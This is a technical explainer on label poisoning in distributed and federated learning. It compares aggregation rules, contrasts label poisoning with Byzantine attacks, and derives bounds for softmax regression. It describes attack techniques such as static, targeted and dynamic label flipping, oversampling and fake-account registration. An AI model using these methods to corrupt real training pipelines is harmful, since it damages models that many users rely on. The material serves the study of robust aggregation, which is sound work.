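# Label poisoning in distributed learning: workers that follow the protocol but train on corrupted labels

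## How distributed training works and how a server combines updates

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer, called a worker, holds part of the data and calculates how the model should change to fit that part better. A central machine, the server, collects the proposed changes, combines them into one, applies it to the model and sends the new model back to the workers. The workers may be machines in a single data centre, or phones that belong to millions of people.

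Much of this training is supervised, which means that every example comes with a label giving the answer the model should produce, such as "spam" for an email or "7" for an image of a handwritten seven. In a label-poisoning attack, some workers train on wrong labels. They run the same procedure as the others and send messages of the same form, but their messages push the model towards wrong answers. The harm depends largely on the rule the server uses to combine the messages.

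### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters, written $x$ below. A loss function measures how badly the model does on an example. The gradient of the loss is a list of the same length as $x$ that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and training consists of many such steps.

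The distributed version below follows *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024). Of the $W$ workers, $R$ are honest, meaning they follow the protocol on correctly labelled data. Round $t$ runs as follows.

1. The server broadcasts the current model $x^t$ to all workers.
2. Worker $w$ picks one of its $J$ local examples at random and computes the gradient $g_w^t$ of the loss on that example.
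3. The worker blends this gradient into a running average of its earlier ones, its momentum: $m_w^t = (1-\alpha)\,m_w^{t-1} + \alpha\, g_w^t$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
4. The worker sends $m_w^t$ to the server.
5. The server combines the $W$ messages by some rule, Agg, and takes a step of size $\gamma$: $x^{t+1} = x^t - \gamma \cdot \text{Agg}(m_1^t, \dots, m_W^t)$.

A poisoned worker follows the same steps, except that the example it picks in step 2 may have a wrong label.

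Workers use momentum because a gradient from a single example is noisy. One badly written 4 can produce a gradient that points far away from the average over all of a worker's data. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value in the experiments of Peng and colleagues, each new gradient makes up a tenth of the message, and the message reflects roughly the last ten gradients. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, recommended worker momentum as a defence. The noise of honest workers is independent from round to round, so averaging multiplies its variance by about $\alpha$. Averaging does not weaken an attacker's push if it is in the same direction every round, and there is less noise to hide it. Lasting differences between honest workers also survive the averaging. In the convergence proof of Peng and colleagues, reducing $\alpha$ shrinks the noise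 term but not the term for differences between the workers' data.

The goal of all this is to minimise the average loss of the honest workers only:

$$\min_x f(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{w \in \mathcal{R}} f_w(x), \qquad f_w(x) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} f_{w,j}(x).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of honest workers and $f_{w,j}(x)$ is the loss on the $j$-th example of worker $w$. The objective excludes all data from poisoned workers, including their correctly labeled examples. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same objective and also assumes that the server does not know which workers are honest. If the server knew, it would average the honest workers' messages and ignore the rest. Since it doesn't, it needs a rule that comes close to that average whichever workers are honest.

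### Federated learning

In a data centre, the operator usually has the whole dataset and divides it among the workers. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed and named federated learning, in which each device keeps the data it produced and sends only model updates. The team, at Google, had phones in mind. Photographs and typed text are private, sometimes large, and quite different from the public datasets a company could train on instead. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, and how the technique grew to millions of devices.

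To reduce communication, federated systems often let workers take several training steps before reporting to the server. In federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues introduced, the server picks a random fraction of the workers in each round. Each runs gradient descent on its local data and returns its model. The server then averages the models, giving more weight to workers with more examples. If every worker takes only one step, using all its data, the result is the same as averaging gradients. The survey *Foundational Models and Federated Learning* (2025) found FedAvg in most of the articles it covered, so some form of plain averaging remains the usual choice.

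The server receives only a long vector of numbers, not the labels, so it cannot open an image marked "7" and find that it shows a 1. Often no person has checked the labels either, because they come from ordinary use, as McMahan and colleagues point out. The next word someone types is the label for a model that predicts the next word, and a user who deletes or shares a photo labels it by doing so.

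### Identical and heterogeneous data

Suppose the operator shuffles the images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, and divides them at random among ten workers. Every worker gets about the same share of every digit, and the data are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The workers' gradients then differ only by chance, so a message that lies far from the others is good grounds for suspicion.

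Now sort the images instead, so that one worker gets all the zeros, the next all the ones, and so on. Early in training, the worker with the sevens computes a gradient that makes the model readier to answer "7" to almost anything, and the other nine gradients hold this in check. The messages differ widely although all ten workers are honest, and only their average is a sensible update. Peng and colleagues measure this spread by the heterogeneity $\xi$, an upper bound on the distance between any honest worker's gradient and the average honest gradient:

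$$\max_{w \in \mathcal{R}} \|\nabla f_w(x) - \nabla f(x)\| \le \xi \quad \text{for every } x.$$

To produce cases between these extremes, researchers commonly draw each worker's shares of the ten digits from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. A concentration parameter, here $\beta$, sets how even the shares tend to be. With very large $\beta$, every worker has the overall mix of classes, and as $\beta$ approaches 0, each worker ends up with a single class chosen at random. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) explored this whole range in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 workers with 500 images each and trained with FedAvg. Even with no attacker, heterogeneity lowered accuracy to 30.1% in the most skewed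 settings. Server-side momentum raised it to 76.9%, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training on the pooled data.

The meaning of a given $\beta$ depends on the convention used. Hsu and colleagues divide $\beta$ among the classes, so with ten equally common classes, $\beta = 1$ puts 0.1 on each. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) puts the full value on every class. At $\beta = 1$, two images drawn at random from one worker's share belong to the same class with an average probability of 0.55 under the first convention and 0.18 under the second, compared with 0.10 for an even mix. Peng and colleagues use three splits in their experiments: i.i.d., Dirichlet with $\beta = 1$, and one class per worker. They cite Hsu and colleagues for the Dirichlet split but call it "mild", which seems to fit the second convention better because its splits are more even.

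### Four rules for combining messages

The mean aggregator adds up all $W$ messages and divides by $W$, with no protection against bad messages. *FABA* (Xia, Tao and colleagues, 2019) proves that one worker that knows the other messages can make the average equal any vector $r$ by sending $W \cdot r$ minus the sum of the others. This requires a Byzantine worker, one that may break the protocol and send any message. Robust aggregators limit how far a few such messages can move the result.

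*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which handles the parameters one at a time. For each parameter, the server sorts the $W$ numbers it received, discards the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest, and averages the remaining $W - 2b$, where $b$ is the number of bad workers the server wants to guard against. Because the server sorts the numbers for each parameter separately, it may discard a worker's number for one parameter and keep that worker's number for the next.

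FABA, the rule Xia and colleagues proposed, keeps or drops each message as a whole. The server averages all the messages and drops the one farthest from that average. It repeats this with the remaining messages, computing a new average each time, until it has dropped $b$ messages. It then outputs the average of the other $W - b$. Like the trimmed mean, FABA needs a value for $b$, which the server has to guess. Xia and colleagues suggest starting with few removals and raising the number during training if there seem to be more bad workers than expected.

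Centred clipping, from Karimireddy and colleagues, drops nothing. It starts from a reference point $v$, by default the combined message of the previous round, and looks at the difference $y_w - v$ between each message $y_w$ and that point. If the difference is no longer than a radius $\tau$, it stays as it is. If it is longer, the server shrinks it to length $\tau$ without changing its direction. The server then adds the average of these differences to $v$:

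$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W} (y_w - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|y_w - v\|}\right).$$

The server can repeat this with $v_{\text{new}}$ as the reference point, though Karimireddy and colleagues found that one pass is often enough. In one pass, no worker can shift the result by more than $\tau/W$, however large its message. Karimireddy and colleagues got stable accuracy on CIFAR-10 with radii of 0.1, 10 and 1000. But the radius for which Peng and colleagues prove their guarantee depends on the poisoned fraction and on how far honest messages lie from their own average, and the server can't observe either.

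### What trimming saves and what it costs

Suppose five workers each send one number for a single parameter. The four honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The server guards against one bad worker, so $b = 1$.

Suppose first that the fifth worker is faulty and sends 100. The goal is to recover the honest average, 1.05. The mean is 104.2 / 5 = 20.84, about twenty times the honest average. The trimmed mean drops the highest value, 100, and the lowest, 0.9, and averages the other three to get 1.10. This discards one honest value, but the error is only 0.05.

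Suppose instead that the fifth worker is honest but has unusual data. It holds all the sevens, this parameter matters for recognising sevens, and it sends 6. The honest average now includes all five workers, so it is 10.2 / 5 = 2.04, and the mean returns exactly that. The trimmed mean drops 6 and 0.9 and returns 1.10 again, a little over half the correct value. The table also shows results for FABA and one pass of centred clipping with $v = 1$ and $\tau = 1$.

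| | Faulty worker sends 100 | Honest worker sends 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest average (the target) | 1.05 | 2.04 |
| Mean | 20.84 | 2.04 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| FABA | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Centred clipping | 1.24 | 1.24 |

Each robust rule returns the same number in both columns, because beyond a certain distance the size of the fifth message no longer affects the result. This is still true of centred clipping with a wider radius. With $\tau = 5$ it returns 2.04 in both cases, which is correct if the fifth worker is honest but nearly double the target if it is faulty.

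The error also does not average out over many rounds. The worker with the sevens has the same data in every round, so its messages tend to stay unusual, and momentum makes them more consistently unusual.

Karimireddy and colleagues produced a related failure in real training with no attacker present. They thinned out MNIST so that each class had half as many images as the one before, shuffled the images among 16 workers, and had each worker compute its gradient from one image at a time. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum, which keeps only the message closest to most of the others, reached no more than 75% accuracy. The models had learned only the two most common classes, which make up 75% of such a dataset. The trimmed mean and centred clipping were not limited in this way. The outlying messages here came from rare images, which any worker might draw. When one worker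 holds all the rare images, the assumption that Xia and colleagues make for FABA, that honest gradients lie close together, is also in doubt. They consider it easy to satisfy when the server deals out random slices of one dataset, but concede that it may fail when workers keep their own datasets.

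## What counts as label poisoning, and how it differs from a Byzantine attack

Suppose a university trains a spam filter on its members' email, with each member's computer acting as a worker. The sender writes the text of each email, and the member who receives it labels it as spam or legitimate. A member who wants spam to get through can mark it as legitimate with one click, but can't rewrite emails that other people sent or, on a well-secured system, alter the training software. Peng and colleagues use a similar email system to explain why they study attackers who control only labels. *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (2023) mentions an earlier label-only attack that let more spam through a filter without changing how it handled normal mail. An attacker who also sends emails into the system controls some of the text too, so the restriction to labels no longer holds.

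### The definition

Each training example has features $a$, such as the words of an email or the pixels of an image, and a label $b$. Let $\ell(x; a, b)$ be the loss of model $x$ on that example. The local losses of an honest worker (left) and a poisoned worker (right) are

$$f_w(x) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \ell(x; a_j, b_j), \qquad \tilde f_w(x) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \ell(x; a_j, \tilde b_j).$$

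Regular and poisoned workers both have clean features and use the same form of loss function. A poisoned worker's label $\tilde b_j$ may differ from the correct label $b_j$ for any share of its examples, up to all of them. Peng and colleagues also require the poisoned worker to follow the protocol exactly, which includes drawing its examples uniformly at random.

An attacker who can change only the labels has few choices in any one round. If the worker draws an image from a ten-class dataset, the attacker can choose among only ten gradients, one for each possible label. Peng and colleagues also use the clean features in their convergence proof. They assume that the same bound on the noise from drawing single examples holds for honest and poisoned workers, arguing that changing only the labels does not change this noise drastically.

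The definition does not specify motive, what the attacker knows, or whether the labels can change after training begins. Other papers make different choices on the last two points.

### The Byzantine model

The term "Byzantine" comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), who posed the Byzantine Generals Problem for computer systems with faulty components. Generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan, but they can communicate only by messenger and some may be traitors. All loyal generals must end up with the same value for what each general reported, and if that general is loyal, it must be the value he actually sent. Traitors can send anything, and may tell one general to attack and another to retreat. In distributed learning with a server, a Byzantine worker can also send anything, but it reports only to the server, so it can't send conflicting reports to different recipients.

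Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, studied this kind of failure in stochastic gradient descent, which is training on randomly drawn examples. They proved that every update rule based on a linear combination of the messages, including plain averaging, is vulnerable to a single Byzantine worker. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) allows Byzantine messages to vary between machines and rounds, and also counts a machine that sends nothing as Byzantine. In one of the attacks in *Phocas* (2018), the attackers know every correct gradient, and 6 of the 20 messages are the negative sum of those gradients multiplied by $10^{20}$, which no choice of labels would produce.

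| | Byzantine worker | Label-poisoned worker |
|---|---|---|
| Can choose | Any message, or none | The labels of its own examples |
| Can know | Everything the server and the honest workers exchange | Varies by paper, from nothing about the model to the data distributions of all honest workers |
| Can change during training | Its message, in every round | Nothing, or its labels, depending on the paper |
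| Can coordinate | Without limit | At least a shared rule for choosing labels |

Every label-poisoned worker therefore fits the Byzantine model, so any guarantee against all Byzantine workers also covers label poisoning. A Byzantine worker's extra freedom may let it do more harm, but Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that for one class of problems the best achievable training error is of the same order under both threats.

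Papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows because they have different purposes. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, wanted an attack that a non-expert could carry out. Their attackers edit the data on their own devices and need to know nothing about the model type, parameters or training process. Boudou and colleagues, who prove worst-case guarantees, let the attacker know the data distributions of all honest workers. In their Byzantine model, the Byzantine workers also see all traffic between the honest workers and the server, and can adapt to it. A label-poisoning attacker can use extra knowledge only to choose labels.

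The two attacks also differ in the messages they can produce and the access they require. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compares data poisoning with model poisoning, in which the attacker writes the message directly. Many papers treat model poisoning as another name for the Byzantine threat. One example in the paper is the function $\max(u, v)$, whose derivative with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. The training code will compute one of those two values at that step whatever data the attacker supplies, but an attacker who controls the message can substitute any number. To control the message, however, the attacker has to break into the device and stay there, while a data poisoner only needs access to the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore think an attacker could realistically control up to about 0.1% of the workers in a large federated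 system for data poisoning, and up to about 0.01% for model poisoning.

### Other kinds of bad data

Data poisoning can change features as well as labels. According to *UTrace* (2024), its most studied form is the backdoor attack, in which the attacker wants the model to misclassify any input that contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. The attacker typically adds the trigger to some training images. This changes the features, so the attack is not label poisoning even if the attacker also changes the labels of those images.

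An attacker can also do harm without any wrong labels. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, analyse an attack that selects which examples a corrupted party supplies. The attacker draws an example from that party's real distribution, simulates the rest of training with random draws, and scores the resulting model from 0 (good) to 1 (bad). The attacker submits the example with a probability equal to the score, and otherwise draws a new one and repeats the procedure. This favours examples that lead to worse models, but every submitted example is correctly labelled if the honest data contain no label errors.

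The threat model of Mahloujifar and colleagues separates how many parties the attacker controls from how far each one departs from honest behaviour. The attacker picks $k$ of the $m$ parties before training starts. Each example from a corrupted party must come from a distribution within statistical distance $q$ of the party's honest one (they write $p$ for this distance). The statistical distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With $q = 0.2$, for instance, the attacker could replace a fifth of a party's examples and leave the rest alone, while $q = 1$ imposes no restriction. The attacker may also use all the examples already supplied by the parties. Unlike workers in federated learning, these parties broadcast the labelled examples themselves. If training already has some constant probability of error, the attacker can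 raise it by an amount proportional to $q \cdot k/m$.

This scheme covers label poisoning. Suppose a party's dataset has ten equally common classes and each image has one correct label. Relabeling all its dog images as cats changes a tenth of the examples, so $q = 0.1$, while giving every image a wrong label makes $q = 1$.

### Partly corrupted workers and careless annotators

Farhadkhani and colleagues distinguish between fully and partly corruptible local data. A share $\delta$ of the workers hold fully corruptible data, where the attacker may alter every example. Each remaining worker holds $J$ examples, of which the attacker may alter $c$, and nobody knows which ones. The training objective counts only the $J - c$ examples of each such worker that the attacker cannot alter. The attacker may alter features as well as labels.

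For example, let ten workers hold 100 images each. If one worker's data are fully corruptible and the others' are safe, the attacker can alter 100 of the 1,000 images. If every worker has ten corruptible images, the total is again 100. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the best achievable error is

$$\delta \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\mu} + \frac{c}{J} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

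Here $\zeta^2$ bounds the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their mean, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of single-example gradients within one worker, and $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. With one bad worker the error is of order $0.1\,\zeta^2/\mu$, and with ten bad images per worker it is of order $0.1\,\sigma^2/\mu$. Concentrating the damage in a few workers is therefore worse when workers differ greatly from one another. To reach this error, each honest worker sends a trimmed mean of its own examples' gradients, and the server takes a trimmed mean of the workers' messages.

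Peng and colleagues also let a poisoned worker keep some correct labels, but they sort whole workers into honest and poisoned. This causes trouble when the wrong labels come from carelessness. If a well-meaning hospital contributes 100 scans and its tired annotators have mislabelled five, the hospital counts as a poisoned worker, because the definition does not mention intent. A given set of labels leads to the same gradients whether an attacker or a tired annotator produced it, so the server can't tell from the messages who did. But the two are likely to produce different errors, since annotators tend to confuse things that look alike, while an attacker can look for the labels that do the most damage.

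The training objective ignores the hospital's 95 correct scans if the hospital is classed as poisoned, and includes its five wrong labels if it is classed as honest. Neither is satisfactory, and if every worker has a few label errors, the strict reading leaves no honest workers. The model with partly corruptible data works better here because it keeps the 95 correctly labeled scans in the objective and leaves out the five mislabeled ones. It also seems the more natural description of ordinary label noise spread over many workers.

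### Common flipping rules

Most experiments use label flipping, in which a fixed or adaptive rule replaces one class label with another. The table gives the share of a poisoned worker's labels that changes, assuming the worker holds ten classes in equal numbers.

| Rule | New label | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Static flipping | $b$ becomes $9 - b$ | All |
| Source to target | One chosen class becomes another | 10% |
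| Flipping with probability $p$ | As in one of the rules above, but each eligible label changes only with probability $p$ | $p$ times the share above |
| Dynamic flipping | The class the model finds least likely | Nearly all once the model is accurate |

Static flipping replaces each label $b$ with $C - 1 - b$, where the $C$ classes are numbered from 0. With ten classes, 0 becomes 9, 1 becomes 8, and so on. If $C$ is odd, this rule leaves the middle class unchanged, so Shejwalkar and colleagues give $C - b$ instead. That formula turns 0 into $C$, which isn't a valid label, so an implementation has to treat class 0 separately.

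Tolpegin and colleagues study attacks that change labels from a source class to a target class. In one of their attacks on CIFAR-10, every poisoned worker relabels all its aeroplane images as birds. The attacker wants the model to mistake aeroplanes for birds but otherwise work normally, which makes the attack harder to notice than one that lowers accuracy overall.

An attacker can vary the strength of an attack by changing the flipping probability, $p$. Peng and colleagues do this for static flipping, raising $p$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, also include a flipping probability in their source-to-target rule, but set it to 1 in their experiments.

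Dynamic flipping exists in two versions. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who introduced it for federated learning, assume that the attacker can't see the model being trained. The attacker instead trains a substitute on the compromised workers' correctly labelled data. Before federated training begins, the attacker relabels each example once, using the class with the lowest probability under the substitute. The attack did less damage when the substitute had a different architecture from the real model. Peng and colleagues cite this work but replace the substitute with the current global model $x^t$, so the attacker needs access to that model and can change the labels in every round.

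### Border cases

Papers differ on whether a worker that relabels its data in every round counts as label-poisoned. Peng and colleagues' definition does not require fixed labels, and their experiments include such a worker. Boudou and colleagues require the attacker to construct the dataset before training starts, so their guarantees for data poisoning do not automatically extend to a worker that relabels during training. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) lists an "on-off" form of label flipping, which raises the same problem if the worker switches between correct and wrong labels during training.

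Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that attackers of this kind matter in practice. In the production systems they describe, the app makes predictions with a separate model from the one in training, so querying the app reveals nothing about the model in training. To read that model, the attacker has to break into the device, and could then send harmful messages directly, which is the stronger attack. This is a good reason to expect few such attackers, but the case can still be useful for theory. For softmax regression, a simple classifier, Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how far a poisoned worker's gradient can lie from the honest average. The limit holds for any labels, including labels that change from round to round.

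A worker may also train on its poisoned examples more often than the protocol prescribes. Shah and Ghosh study this in models that generate images of a requested class. Their attackers relabel one class and give its examples $r$ times the normal weight, with $r = 5$ in the experiments. If a worker holds 100 images and relabels its ten 3s as 2s, those ten get $50/140$, or about 36%, of the training weight instead of the usual 10%. Shah and Ghosh call this data poisoning, though their attackers control the training loop. Under the definition of Peng and colleagues, it breaches the protocol because a worker must draw all its examples with equal probability.

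The breach is mild because the message is still based on a weighted average of gradients from real images. A worker whose images were 36% 3s could send nearly the same message while following the protocol. An attacker with no access to the code could get the same effect by storing five copies of every 3. This is data poisoning in the wider sense, because it changes the dataset and not just its labels.

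Scaling is a clearer case, because a worker that computes a gradient from wrong labels and then multiplies it by ten has broken the protocol, and only the Byzantine model covers it. Shejwalkar and colleagues enlarge the update through the data alone. They pool the examples of all compromised workers, flip the labels, and add copies with random noise in the features. In their federated setting, a worker makes a fixed number of passes over its data, so a larger dataset means more training steps, and they observed that the update grows with the amount of flipped data. They consider poisoned datasets of up to 100 times the average size realistic. Because the noisy copies have altered features, this is again data poisoning but not label poisoning. Adding copies would not enlarge the messages in the protocol of Peng and colleagues, where a worker uses one example per round however many it holds.

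Finally, one person may register many workers. Tolpegin and colleagues list this as one way to get malicious participants into a system, along with taking over other people's devices and bribing their owners. Each account that follows the protocol but trains on wrongly labelled data is a label-poisoned worker, because the definition applies to workers, not to the people behind them. Registering more such accounts raises the poisoned fraction $\delta$. With nine honest workers, $\delta = 0.1$ if the attacker has one account and $\delta = 0.5$ if the attacker has nine. Shejwalkar and colleagues leave mass registration out of their threat models because they assume a production system has adequate protection against fake accounts. They think a provider that let someone run millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning.

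## How far wrong labels can move a worker's message

The harm from label poisoning depends on the poisoned fraction $\delta$ and on how far each poisoned worker's gradient can lie from the average honest gradient. Peng and colleagues call this distance the disturbance and assume that it has an upper limit $A$:

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f_w(x)\| \le A \quad \text{for every poisoned worker } w \text{ and every model } x.$$

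The limit also applies to momentum, because a running average of gaps that are each at most $A$ is at most $A$, apart from the noise of sampling single examples. A Byzantine worker has no such limit. Whether a label-poisoned worker has one depends on the model and the loss function.

### One wrong label in softmax regression

Softmax regression keeps one list of weights, $x_k$, for each of the $K$ classes. For an example with features $a$, it gives class $k$ the probability

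$$p_k = \frac{\exp(x_k^\top a)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp(x_l^\top a)},$$

and the loss is $-\log p_b$, where $b$ is the label. The gradient consists of $K$ blocks, one per class. The block for class $k$ is

$$\nabla_{x_k}\ell = -a\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{b=k\} - p_k\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{b=k\}$ is 1 if $k$ is the label and 0 otherwise.

Changing the label from $b$ to $\tilde b$ does not change the probabilities, which depend only on the features and the model, so they cancel when the old gradient is subtracted from the new one. The difference is $a$ in block $b$, $-a$ in block $\tilde b$, and zero in every other block. Its length is $\sqrt{\|a\|^2 + \|a\|^2} = \sqrt{2}\,\|a\|$ for any model and any wrong label the attacker picks.

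A ten-class model whose weights all start at zero initially gives each class a probability of 0.1. Static flipping changes the label of a handwritten 7 to 2.

| Block | Correct label 7 | Wrong label 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 7 | $-0.9a$ | $+0.1a$ | $+a$ |
| Class 2 | $+0.1a$ | $-0.9a$ | $-a$ |
| Each other class | $+0.1a$ | $+0.1a$ | 0 |
| Length over all ten blocks | $0.95\,\|a\|$ | $0.95\,\|a\|$ | $1.41\,\|a\|$ |

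An MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1 typically has a norm of about 9, so one wrong label moves its gradient by about 13.

At the start of training, the two gradients in the table are equally long. Suppose that later in training the model gives the image a probability of 0.99 for class 7 and spreads the rest evenly. The gradient with the correct label is then only about $0.01\,\|a\|$ long, because there is little left to learn from the image. The gradient with the wrong label is $1.41\,\|a\|$ long, over a hundred times as much. The distance between the two is still $\sqrt 2\,\|a\|$, but nearly all of it now comes from the gradient with the wrong label.

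The length of the poisoned gradient depends on which wrong label is used. Its squared length is $\|a\|^2\,(1 + \sum_k p_k^2 - 2p_{\tilde b})$, which is greatest when $p_{\tilde b}$ is smallest. Dynamic flipping picks the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so it produces the longest gradient that any label could give for that example.

Since the shift does not depend on the model, wrong labels only add a linear function of the weights to the loss. They therefore do not affect the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* to analyze networks without a server.

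### From one example to a whole worker

A worker's full gradient is the average over its $J$ examples, so the shifts from different wrong labels can partly cancel. If a worker holds only sevens and relabels them all as twos, every shift falls in the same two blocks, and the full gradient moves by $\sqrt2\,\|\bar a\|$, where $\bar a$ is the worker's average feature vector.

If the worker instead holds all ten digits in equal numbers, static flipping relabels its sevens as twos and its twos as sevens. Block 7 moves by $0.1(\mu_7 - \mu_2)$, where $\mu_k$ is the average image of digit $k$, so whatever the two average images have in common cancels. If the average images of each swapped pair are at most a distance $D$ apart, the whole gradient moves by at most $0.1\sqrt{10}\,D \approx 0.32D$. If the worker relabels only its sevens as twos, nothing cancels, and the gradient moves by $0.14\,\|\mu_7\|$.

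These figures compare a poisoned worker's message with the one it would send if its labels were correct. The disturbance is measured against the average honest gradient, which also depends on the other workers' data. Peng and colleagues bound the disturbance in two steps, for features that are never negative, such as pixel values.

1. Each block of a worker's gradient is an average of its feature vectors, multiplied by factors between $-1$ and 1. With non-negative features, such a block can't be longer than $\bar a$. There are $K$ blocks, so the gradient has length at most $\sqrt K\,\|\bar a\|$, whatever the labels.
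2. The distance between two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. The poisoned gradient and the average honest gradient both obey the limit from step 1.

Together these give

$$A \le 2\sqrt K \,\max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \|\bar a_w\|,$$

where $\bar a_w$ is the average feature vector of worker $w$ and $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of all workers. For ten classes the factor $2\sqrt K$ is 6.32.

The first step can be tightened because the $K$ factors for one example can't all be large. The factor for the label has size $1 - p_b$, and the other factors' sizes add up to the same amount, so the total is at most 2. For each feature, the absolute values of the entries in the $K$ blocks therefore sum to at most twice the feature's average, and no single entry exceeds that average in size. The squares of the entries then sum to at most twice the square of the average. This limits the gradient's norm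 to $\sqrt 2\,\|\bar a\|$ and the disturbance to $2\sqrt2\,\max_w\|\bar a_w\|$. The new factor is about 2.83 for any number of classes, while the original factor would be about 63 with 1,000 classes.

### Why disturbance and heterogeneity have the same order

The heterogeneity $\xi$ bounds the distance between any honest worker's gradient and the average honest gradient. The same two steps give $\xi \le 2\sqrt K\,G$, where $G$ is the largest norm of an honest worker's average feature vector.

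This is only an upper bound, and $\xi$ would be zero if every worker had identical data. For a lower bound, Peng and colleagues assume that each honest worker holds a single class that no other honest worker holds. Since $\xi$ must hold for every model, they need only one model at which the gradients are far apart, and they use the model with all weights at zero.

Consider the worker with the sevens, and only the block for class 7. Its own gradient there is $-(1-\tfrac1K)\,\bar a$. In the average over $R$ honest workers, this contribution is divided by $R$, and the other workers add small terms of the opposite sign, because none of them has a seven. The gap between the worker and the average is therefore at least $(1-\tfrac1R)(1-\tfrac1K)\,\|\bar a\|$. Choosing the worker with the largest average feature vector gives

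$$\Big(1-\frac1R\Big)\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\,G \;\le\; \xi \;\le\; 2\sqrt K\,G.$$

If poisoned workers' features are about as large as honest workers', $A$ has an upper limit of the same form. Peng and colleagues conclude that $A = O(\xi)$, meaning the disturbance is at most a constant times the heterogeneity.

That constant can be large. With nine honest workers and ten classes, the lower bound on $\xi$ is $0.8G$ and the upper bound is $6.32G$, so the proof allows $A$ to be up to 7.9 times $\xi$. The error bounds for training contain the squares of these quantities, so the factor there is 62.5. The tighter limit of $2.83G$ reduces these factors to 3.5 and 12.5.

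The tighter limit also rules out a statement in the 2024 conference version, where Peng and colleagues describe $\xi$ as close to $2\sqrt K\,G$ when the data are sufficiently heterogeneous. With ten classes, $\xi$ is always less than half that value. In the 2025 journal version, they claim only that $\xi$ and $G$ have the same order.

The argument also gives only an upper limit on $A$ relative to $\xi$, and $A$ can be much smaller. A poisoned worker with a balanced mix of digits and few wrong labels may send a message close to the honest average even if the honest workers' messages are far apart. In the 2026 paper, Peng and colleagues write $A = \Theta(\xi)$, which would also require a lower limit on $A$.

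A poisoned worker's gradient can lie about as far from the honest average as the honest gradients do, as a simplified case shows. Suppose nine honest workers hold the digits 0 to 8, one digit each, the poisoned worker holds the nines and relabels them as zeros, and all ten have the same average image, with norm $G$. With all model parameters at zero, every worker's gradient, honest or poisoned, lies $0.94G$ from the honest average. With correct labels, the tenth worker's gradient would lie slightly farther away, at $1.05G$, because no honest worker holds nines. Most of the poisoned worker's distance comes from having only one class, which is true of the honest workers too.

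### Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Peng and colleagues also measured $\xi$ and $A$ during training, with nine honest workers and one poisoned worker. They trained softmax regression and a small perceptron (a simple neural network) on MNIST, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For each model, they computed the smallest values that satisfied the assumptions, under both static and dynamic flipping.

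The disturbance remained bounded in all of these runs. Heterogeneity was lowest with i.i.d. data, higher with the Dirichlet split, and highest with one class per worker, where it came close to $A$ under both attacks. The results are given only as curves, but the marked scale in the conference version goes up to 20 for both MNIST models and 40 for CIFAR-10, which gives a rough idea of the size.

These measurements are more informative than the proof about whether $A$ or $\xi$ is larger, since they show $A$ close to $\xi$ where the proof allows a factor of nearly eight. But they cover only the models reached during training, while the assumptions refer to every possible model. They also cover only two flipping rules, and another choice of labels could produce a larger disturbance.

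### Noise from drawing single examples

The noise bound that Peng and colleagues assume is a limit $\sigma^2$ on the variance of single-example gradients. For a poisoned worker the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_j\,\|\nabla \tilde f_{w,j}(x) - \nabla \tilde f_w(x)\|^2 \le \sigma^2,$$

and honest workers satisfy the same condition with their correct labels. In softmax regression some such limit must exist, because no single-example gradient is longer than $\sqrt2\,\|a\|$. The variance is therefore at most twice the largest squared feature norm, for any labels.

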